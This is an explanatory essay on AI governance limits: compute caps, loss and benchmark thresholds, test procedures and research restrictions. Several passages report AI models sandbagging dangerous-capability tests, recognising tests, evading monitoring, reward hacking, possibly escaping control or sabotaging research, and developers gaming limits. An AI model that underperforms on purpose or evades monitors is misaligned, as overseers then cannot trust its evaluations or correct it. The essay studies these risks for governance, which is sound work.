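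These differences are as large as some of the disagreements about where to set a cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set a numerical cap, one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The invented model is within all of these caps if its compute is counted narrowly, but exceeds both 10^24 and 10^25 if its teacher's compute is included.

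The attempts can also take up a much larger share of the compute than they do here. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a reinforcement learning run on a 32-billion-parameter model that reportedly used about four times as much compute for inference as for training. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed about 80% of the run's compute.

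The EU's exception for public data would be easy to exploit under a cap. If the developer in the example put its synthetic dataset online, the EU total would fall from 1.3×10^24 to 10^24, and the model would become legal although it had not changed. Other developers could then train on the same data without counting the compute used to generate it.

Measurement error causes a similar problem. The European Commission accepts a reported figure if the provider honestly believes the true total is within 30% of it. A developer could report 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.3×10^24. That error matters little when crossing a threshold means more paperwork and testing. A regulator enforcing a ban would need tighter estimates, or would have to set a lower limit to allow for the error.

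### Should a student's total include its teacher?

Much of what a distilled model can do comes from the compute used to train its teacher, so a count that leaves out the teacher is misleadingly low. But if ten students learn from one teacher trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, counting the teacher's compute toward each student adds 2×10^26 FLOP to the total. That double counting would distort a measure of electricity use, but it is less of a problem for a cap meant to prevent dangerous models, because each of the ten students could be dangerous.

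A more serious problem is that the charge doesn't depend on how much the student learned. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 of the teacher's answers would have the same 2×10^25 added to its count as one trained on a trillion tokens of the teacher's output. Much of the recent web also contains text written by large models, so a strict rule might put almost every new model over the cap. The rule would need to exempt models trained on less than some minimum amount of teacher output.

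New York's original clause covered distilled models directly, which avoided the compute calculation. But the State Senate bill defined distillation as training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. Someone would have to test both models to apply that definition, and a smaller model clearly weaker than the larger one might not be covered.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two other ways to close the gap. Regulators could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or divide the threshold by about ten for any model that learns from another. Under a 10^24 cap, the second option would limit students to 10^23 FLOP, and the invented model would be eight times over. The factor of ten is rough. It fits a reinforcement learning agent that needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. But in the language model experiments that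 Pistillo and Villalobos chart, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5, while another distilled model used 50 times less compute than its teacher.

They also describe a developer who trains a large teacher, never releases it, and sells only the students. A cap on training handles this case better than a threshold for released models, because it forbids the teacher's training run even if the teacher is never released. The remaining problem is models that developers trained before the cap. Regulators could list the most capable of these and limit large-scale training on their outputs, without calculating a share of compute for each student. Inspectors with access to a developer's data would probably notice a trillion tokens from a listed model but might well miss a thousand reasoning examples.

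### Adding inference to the total

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the US and the EU convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer raises that by three orders of magnitude, they treat the increase as worth two orders of magnitude of training and count the model as a 10^26 one, which puts it over the EU threshold. (The example actually raises inference to 10^15 FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude.)

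The baseline in this example is much too low. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP at the usual ratio of data to parameters has about 91 billion parameters and uses roughly 1.8×10^11 FLOP per token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore three orders of magnitude above the baseline. Taken literally, the proposal would count almost any chatbot built on this model as a 10^26 one. A workable rule would have to specify the length of a normal answer, and that length has changed a great deal since developers began building reasoning models.

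Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a more general formula:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b determine how much inference counts relative to training. If b is 0.7 times a, ten times as much inference has the same effect on the score as five times as much training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the formula imperfect and don't propose values for the weights.

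No single pair of weights would suit every task. Suppose someone runs a 10^24 FLOP model with 10,000 times its usual inference compute. If b is 0.7 times a, Ord's rule of thumb, the model counts as a 6×10^26 FLOP model. If b is half of a, the low end of the older estimates for general language tasks, it counts as a 10^26 FLOP model. If the task is to recall an obscure fact that the model never learned, the extra inference doesn't help, and the model should still count as a 10^24 FLOP model.

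The formula also doesn't account for plateaus. If the gains on a task stop after the first hundredfold increase in inference, Ord's ratio gives an equivalent of only 2.5×10^25, but the formula keeps adding to the score as inference increases. However, agents in cybersecurity tests had not reached a plateau, and the trade-off between training and inference compute also varies from model to model.

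Even with a perfect weighting, the regulator would still have to decide how much inference compute to count. Adding up all use would penalise popular models, although giving short answers to a thousand people doesn't make a model more capable. Counting the compute for each answer makes more sense, but users can change that amount after release, and anyone who downloads the model can run it for as long as they like. As Ord's paper for Forethought points out, the limit would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Developers could no longer be sure before training that a project was legal, and that certainty is one of the main advantages of a compute limit.

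Ord suggests leaving inference out of the total and setting a lower limit for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of it. Ord's paper gives 10^26 FLOP of pre-training as the ordinary threshold and 10^24 as an example of the lower one. Developers know in advance whether they plan this kind of post-training, so the rule could still be applied before a run begins. However, reasoning training is now normal for leading models, so the lower limit would apply to nearly all of them. The same hundredfold reduction would lower a cap of 10^24 to 10^22, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty only starts to monitor training.

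### Lowering the cap over time

Regulators could also keep a simple count and lower the limit as methods improve. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular reviews of the EU's threshold and continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups.

So far, the political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising it as training runs grow makes sense if the aim is to single out the few most advanced models, but a cap meant to stop models from becoming more capable has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

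If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, the cap has to halve about every seven and a half months, or about every three and a half months if the factor is 10. Annual reviews would be too slow unless regulators initially set the cap at a third or a tenth, respectively, of the level they considered safe, to cover the progress between reviews.

They would also have to guess how fast efficiency will improve. Suppose they lower the cap by a factor of 3 every year, but efficiency improves by a factor of 10. After three years, a run at the legal limit would have about 37 times the effective compute of a run at the original limit. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year, the same schedule would make legal models steadily less capable, and companies would have good reason to lobby against it.

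A falling cap does nothing about models that developers trained legally in earlier years, which people could keep using, train further or distil into new ones. It also can't easily offset growth in inference compute. By Ord's ratio, offsetting a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute would take a 630-fold reduction in training compute. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.6×10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s running at half their top 16-bit speed can deliver in about 2.3 days.

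### A separate limit on post-training

Because reinforcement learning can add so much with so little compute, regulators may want to limit it separately. Of the four proposals with figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, only MIRI's draft treaty separately bans large post-training runs, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

R1-Zero is a good test of this limit. Its pre-trained base can be downloaded, so it is the kind of model the limit is meant for, and reinforcement learning alone made it far better at mathematics.

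That training probably took between 2×10^22 and 7×10^22 FLOP, which is within the limit, but the estimate depends on what share of their top speed DeepSeek's chips averaged. At full speed they would have delivered 3.6×10^23 FLOP, so R1-Zero stayed within the limit if the average was below about 27%. At 50%, the figure the European Commission uses in its worked examples, the total would be 1.8×10^23 FLOP, which is over the limit.

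The lower range is more realistic, so the draft treaty would probably have permitted one of the largest documented gains from post-training. Preventing that gain would require a limit near 10^22 FLOP. The present limit would still restrict the reinforcement learning runs of more recent models, some of which use about as much compute as pre-training.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed changing the US threshold so that fine-tuning would count only if it used more than 15% of the original training compute. They calculated from scaling laws that 14.4% more training compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, about the smallest improvement they could distinguish from chance. The rule was meant to spare the many people who make small changes to existing models. But it would also have excluded R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which used less than 4% as much computing time as its pre-training. Loss is a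 poor basis for such a rule because post-training can greatly improve reasoning without lowering the loss on ordinary text.

A post-training limit also has to apply to the combined compute of successive runs. If inspectors judged each run separately, a developer could carry out ten runs of 9×10^22 FLOP on the same model without breaking a limit of 10^23 FLOP. New York's definition avoids this problem for its own threshold by adding the compute used in all later modifications to that of the original training run.

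### Can a single total be good enough?

Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argue that a single compute total is misleading even when it includes everything, because equal amounts of compute can add very different amounts of ability. For example, the reinforcement learning that greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematical ability added roughly 2% at most to the total compute.

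Regulators could try giving reinforcement learning compute more weight than pre-training compute, but they would need to know how much each FLOP adds to a model's capabilities. That depends on the base model, the reward model and how the developer combines them, and Epoch AI considers these effects poorly understood. Some compute is also hard to assign to one model, such as that used to filter data or generate whole training environments. Other improvements add no training compute. OpenAI's o3, for example, does much better on some tests when it can use tools. Epoch AI and its co-authors say regular updates to a threshold could account for better pre-training methods, but probably not for changes in the whole process of building a model.

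Supporters of thresholds reply that the number only has to pick out models for closer examination. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes training compute as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Epoch AI and its co-authors largely accept this, and expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute.

This is a good defence of a threshold like the EU's, because the regulator can correct mistakes. A provider can argue that its model is harmless and should be exempt, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that is below the threshold. The defence is weaker for a cap, where legality depends on the total. MIRI's draft lets its technical body exempt safe activities above the limit, but a dangerous model below the limit could pass unnoticed. A cap based on a rough total therefore has to be far enough below the level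 at which models become dangerous to allow for everything the total leaves out. On tasks where inference helps most, the margin for inference alone might have to be several hundredfold.

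## Could the limit be set on measured ability instead?

A limit on what a model can do would cover every route to a better model. For example, a ban on models that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided would apply whether a developer used a larger training run, better data, new RL environments or let the model run longer on each task. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit to their compute cap if anyone could predict a model's abilities before training it.

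An ability limit could also cover models that a compute limit misses. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If Anthropic counts compute the way California and New York law does, most of these models fall below those states' threshold for a "frontier" model.

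Regulators would need a measure of ability that is hard to dispute or cheat. Researchers have suggested pre-training loss, indices that combine many benchmarks, and tests for particular dangerous skills.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

When Jakub Pachocki released OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he also proposed that AI developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. No developer would cross the first limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Higher limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

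Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. The OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. This small drop in loss would raise the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token from about 47% to about 50%. He also expects such models to notice more often when someone is testing them. As soon as 2027, AI could find many better pre-training methods in quick succession, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

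IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

### What a loss limit would catch

A loss limit applies to gains from better pre-training methods and data as well as from larger runs. If the 2020 scaling law holds for code, lowering loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five times as much effective compute. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer with a fixed amount of compute reaches 0.70 in about 18 months. A loss limit would prevent this improvement, which a fixed compute cap would allow.

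Mowshowitz reports that, for this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, calls it a natural measure to track and build limits around.

Loss is also more practical than other measures of ability, because developers can forecast it from smaller runs. They can then watch it fall during training and stop before it reaches the limit.

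### Gains that leave loss unchanged

Anthropic's chief science officer is Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that reinforcement learning doesn't change it. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's internal index of ability:

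| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

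Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed environments can train a model to pursue high scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pre-training behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But stronger models are better at recognising tests, so the scores may understate their misalignment.

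In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project say they think the gap could be large enough to defeat the purpose of the limit. They find it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems without crossing the loss limit. They still support the proposal, because once companies have accepted one real limit, they could add others.

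Pachocki lists the same weakness himself, which is a good reason to take the words "and other measurements" in his proposal seriously.

### One number for every developer

The tokenizer problem that may distort OpenAI's loss curve would also affect a legal limit. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a file of 1,000 bytes, and each has a total loss of 240 over the whole file. One tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, so the first model's loss is 0.80 per token and the second's is 0.96. A rule against models below 0.90 would ban the first and allow the second, and a developer could escape the limit by switching to longer tokens. Measuring by byte avoids this:

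bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models then score 0.35.

Developers would also need a common test text in place of OpenAI's private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble one fairly easily. They are more worried about cheating, and give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its average loss on a text with even one Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

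A less obvious version would also work. Suppose one token in 100 contains a certain rare symbol, and a developer trains the model to assign those tokens a probability 22,000 times lower than it otherwise would. Average loss rises by 0.01 × ln 22,000, or 0.1. A model with a loss of 0.70 would then measure 0.80 but keep almost all of its abilities. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a short round of extra training to bring out any skill the developer has hidden. It may still be unclear what counts as cheating, because a developer could have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or to train on something other than next-token prediction.

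Choosing the limit would also be partly a guess. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is never completely predictable, and nobody knows the lowest loss possible. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the loss that training could still remove if that floor is 0.30, and 38% if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects small falls near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence, so equal falls in loss would not bring equal gains in ability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

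Finally, companies could keep discovering better pre-training methods that the limit prevents them from fully using. If regulators later relaxed the limit, or one company broke it, models could improve very quickly. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would also limit the research.

### Indices of many benchmarks

An index built from tests of finished models includes the gains from post-training. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from nearly 40 benchmarks using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It relies on a statistical model similar to those used to mark school tests that contain different questions. In a standard version of such a model,

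expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the ability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Fitting the equation to all the scores at once gives every model a place on one scale, even if two models never took the same test.

The index measures improvements that loss does not. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

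The measurement isn't very precise, though. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 140.9 to 143.7. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about two and a half months of progress, and o1-mini's covers more than four months. A regulator would have to decide what to do about a model whose interval includes the limit.

A limit on measured ability would also depend on which benchmarks were used. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and runs some tests itself, so that companies can't report only their best results. Anthropic's internal version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a reference entry titled *Epoch AI*. If a law used public benchmarks, developers would know exactly what the regulator would test, but outsiders could not check the result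 if the benchmarks were private.

A single index can also miss a dangerous model, because one that is superb at attacking computer networks but mediocre at everything else would have a modest overall score. Some companies therefore have separate thresholds for particular skills. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI presented this as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment during training, whereas a legal limit at the same threshold could have required the company to stop.

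### How the tester runs the model

A problem with all of these tests is that a model's score depends on how much computation it gets and on the rules of the test. McFadyen and colleagues measured this in their study of inference compute. In the main experiment, they ran six models, three successive releases each from OpenAI and Anthropic, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Each model made ten runs at every task, and in only five of them was it told after each submission whether its answer was right. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second model ended the run if the answers became repetitive.

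The table compares the largest token budget in typical published evaluations with the budget in the study.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
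| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. On the first two benchmarks, the gain varied between models by almost as much as the average gain. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

The rules for submitting answers mattered about as much as the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. Splitting 5 million tokens across ten attempts instead of using them all on one, and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average score from 42% to 61%. If a law banned models that score above 50%, a typical model in this study would be legal under one procedure and illegal under the other.

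The researchers also found no ceiling in cybersecurity. In earlier results from ten models on 71 hacking exercises, all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones mostly kept improving, so a test with a fixed token budget may understate the ability of new models more than that of old ones.

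McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets, stating the procedure in full, and comparing models only at equal budgets. A regulator could make results comparable by writing one procedure into law. But users don't have to follow the test procedure, and someone with a better scaffold or more tokens could get higher performance from a model that tested below the limit. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they used one simple scaffold. An ability limit therefore needs a safety margin, just as a compute cap does.

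The cost of thorough testing shouldn't be an obstacle. Five attempts at each of the 71 exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most about 18 billion tokens. At the $15 per million that Mechanize assumed, that would cost about $270,000.

### Abilities that appear after the test

Even careful testers can only measure what they can try. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from the base model or standard post-training.

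More inference compute is one source of such gains. A Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own attempts. Gemini 3 is generally a better model than DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek-V3.2 beat it on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Scaffolds and tools can also make a model more capable. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a debugger and a tool for reading code, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out cyberattacks. A scaffold costs far less than a training run, and anyone can copy it once the design is known.

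Other gains depend on assets the developer doesn't have. A government might combine a model with classified weapons research or a secret list of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would have. A tester without access to the same data can't estimate such a gain.

One proposal is for developers to estimate what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the model's absolute maximum ability. Developers could work with national security agencies to test models using restricted data, and repeat their tests after release whenever someone finds a better technique. They could also forecast the gap between a model's tested ability and what users will later achieve with it. Forecasting looks most promising for inference, where performance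 follows fairly regular curves, and least promising for secret assets.

Goemans and colleagues would also apply some duties to more than the model. A company that builds a hacking agent much more capable than the model inside it might have to test the whole agent. Regulators could examine how a developer makes decisions about risk, and set rules for how agents identify themselves and interact. These measures won't prevent all misuse, so Goemans and colleagues also recommend defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

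One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. Goemans and colleagues accept that most of the impressive examples used models at or near the frontier, but reply that as cheap, widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things, even if the best results still come from the best models. Critics may also consider the alternatives impractical or premature. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge serious legal and technical obstacles, but argue that governments should start work without waiting until it is clear that testing models in advance has failed.

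Repeating tests after release helps only if someone can act on the results. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. Regulators would probably need to set the limit lower for downloadable models, to allow for years of better scaffolds and cheaper inference.

### Testing early enough

Unlike a compute cap, an ability test can be run only once the model exists. By then someone could steal the model, and if it can escape human control, running the test may itself be dangerous.

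Developers can reduce this risk by testing a model during training. Anthropic tested two partly trained versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, as well as later versions. But a skill can appear with little warning. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before one began to produce major results. A regulator could combine the two measures by making developers pause at agreed levels of loss and test for dangerous skills before continuing. Each pause would need to include some post-training, because a raw model may show little of what it could do after reinforcement learning.

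### Models and companies that hold back

A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had another model check for this in a random sample of 1,000 records from its dangerous-ability tests of Opus 4.6. The company thought it unlikely that the model would sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that developers can rely on this assumption, and expects the method to fail just when a model becomes dangerous.

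The extra training that Larsen and colleagues suggest as a safeguard against cheating companies could also help when a model hides its own abilities. If a model fails hacking exercises on purpose, rewarding it for every success may reveal the hidden skill. This works less well for skills that take a lot of work to score, and a capable enough model might resist it. Pre-training loss is probably harder for a model to fake, since pre-training rewards it only for predicting text well.

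Under a legal limit, companies would also have a motive to make their models score low, because a high score could make a model illegal. They could test it with a weak scaffold or a small token budget, or train it to fail the regulator's questions. Epoch AI warns that developers can now make their models look better than they are by training for particular benchmarks. The regulator would have to run the tests itself, keep the questions private and try hard to get the best possible score.

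According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine benchmarks such as the Epoch index with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and would track how much AI speeds up research. He would also place outside auditors in the companies and have developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. A waiting period that applies to every new frontier model doesn't depend on a test score, so neither the model nor the company could avoid it by lowering the score.

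## Could research on training methods, data and environments be restricted?

A waiting period restricts only one of the tools that AI researchers use. MIRI's draft treaty goes much further and would restrict most research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a compute cap needs it because models improve through both compute and better methods. If a treaty limited only one, they say, developers could still use the other.

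### Why a cap might need a research ban

As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models need fewer chips, so a cap gets harder to enforce. A gradual decline in the number of chips needed would give inspectors some warning, but a sudden drop might not. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer alone equalled around two years of ordinary progress. They also worry about new kinds of AI that need far fewer chips than today's. They argue that much better methods probably exist, because people learn from far less data than language models do.

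The case for a ban is weaker if most past gains depended on ever larger training runs, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. But the treaty might have to last for decades, and even at Patel and Han's low estimate of 1.57-fold a year, efficiency would rise about 90-fold in ten years.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

Article VIII restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it. It also covers ways to spread training across many small groups of chips, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

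The draft treaty would let a division of its technical body decide which restricted research is controlled and which is prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and open it to the division for review. Prohibited research would have to stop, and nobody could fund, teach, publish or host it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move the boundary between the two classes immediately, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change beyond 30 days. A university course on efficient training could therefore become illegal if its topic were reclassified as prohibited.

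### Data, environments and prompts

The draft's broad definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes network designs, training algorithms, data curation and data generation. It excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so scaffolds and repeated attempts seem to be exempt too. Yet the commentary on Article VIII says the ban should cover better algorithms for inference. Building a scaffold that lets a legal model make good use of 100 times more tokens could therefore be exempt under the definition and still be work that the commentary says the ban should cover.

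The definition doesn't mention RL environments, but it is open-ended. An environment produces the attempts that a model learns from, so a regulator could reasonably treat building one as data generation. But a single environment usually looks like work on a particular use, and the draft encourages such work. For example, a copy of an accounting program with 200 bookkeeping tasks teaches a model bookkeeping. A developer who buys thousands of such environments may get a much more capable general model, even though none of the suppliers appeared to be working on superintelligence.

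Environments also closely resemble the tests regulators need to find dangerous abilities, since both consist of tasks, software and a check. It would probably work better to let people write the tasks but require permission to train a general-purpose model on them.

Data curation is just as hard to separate from ordinary business. The filter used to build the DataComp-LM dataset is a simple program that scores web pages, and a search engine company has good reasons to build a similar one.

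### The list of approved techniques

For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft would allow only techniques on an approved list kept by the technical body. American and Chinese inspectors would check the training code against the list before a run began. An unfamiliar method in the code would also be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

This design is sensible because inspectors don't have to judge how dangerous each new idea is. It also gives developers less reason to do secret research, since they couldn't use the resulting methods in any monitored run.

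A developer could still train with an approved algorithm on much better tasks. Inspectors would have access to the training data and could refuse permission, but Article IV contains no standard for judging how much a dataset or a set of environments will add to a model's capabilities.

The list also doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP. The fine-tuning run in *s1*, which roughly doubled a model's score on a mathematics competition, used less than a four-hundredth of that. All the experiments behind the transformer used about 4×10^19 FLOP. Somebody could therefore make a discovery as important as the transformer without an inspector ever reading the code, so governments would have to enforce the ban by watching people.

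### Can governments keep track of the researchers?

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations, and lets people securely report banned discoveries they made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. Another article would offer whistleblowers legal protection and asylum.

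Scher and colleagues think such checks may be feasible because few people can do frontier research. The published contributor lists for six leading models add up to 2,708 names. Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail to count, so Scher and colleagues estimate about 5,000 technical staff in all. The number who are critical to progress is probably in the hundreds. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget. A wider group of about 70,000 people attends the top AI conferences.

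Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take about 20 interviews per working day, and 70,000 people would take about 280. Two large governments could manage either. Telling whether people are being truthful is harder, and the authors accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

The figure of 5,000 probably also leaves out most of the outside programmers, accountants and lawyers who write tasks for environment companies. If their work counted as restricted research, the agencies would have many more people to watch.

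AI systems make head counts even less useful. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that it wasn't obvious that existing models could substantially advance AI research. That is hard to assume now, because METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast, largely thanks to AI. A small team with thousands of agents could do the work of a much larger team, and the agents wouldn't appear in employment records.

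Auditors inside companies could look at what the agents do. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators get less, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Auditors sent by a foreign government would probably meet more resistance.

### Nuclear secrets, recombinant DNA and cryptography

Scher and colleagues cite historical precedents to show that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work. One is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The courts have not settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court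 could rule.

The law restricts the spread of nuclear knowledge, while the treaty would stop the research itself. Nuclear secrecy also began inside a government programme, whereas companies and universities around the world already know a great deal about training AI. Someone who learns how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium. AI developers similarly need chips, but better training methods reduce the number needed. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the controls, and Scher and colleagues consider even a single failure unacceptable for superintelligence.

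Scientists have sometimes accepted limits on their own work. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, researchers agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA that contains toxin genes, but let the rest of the field continue. A ban on improving general-purpose AI, by contrast, would be compulsory and would stop the main work of some very large companies.

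Some AI researchers want their field to slow down. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. Signing that letter is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to give up their own research.

Cryptography is a closer match, because people can copy its methods and run them on ordinary computers. Until 1996 the United States used arms export rules to restrict private work on cryptography, and it has also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. This shows that a government can restrict mathematical knowledge for years, but it is less encouraging for a ban that has to work everywhere and may have to last for decades.

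Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else. From 1994 an international centre gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build weapons. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

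A narrower rule would restrict the AI systems that researchers use rather than the researchers themselves. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The public would also probably get new models before companies could use them to build the next ones.

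The rule has the most effect when progress is fastest. If models' usefulness for research doubles every year, a nine-month-old model is about 60% as useful as the newest one. If it doubles every three months, the older model is only an eighth as useful. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a speed limit on AI research among five principles for US legislation. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan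 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by 14 points a year. At that rate, nine months of progress adds about 10.5 points, and 60 to 90 days adds about 2.3 to 3.5. Fourteen days adds about half a point, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score.

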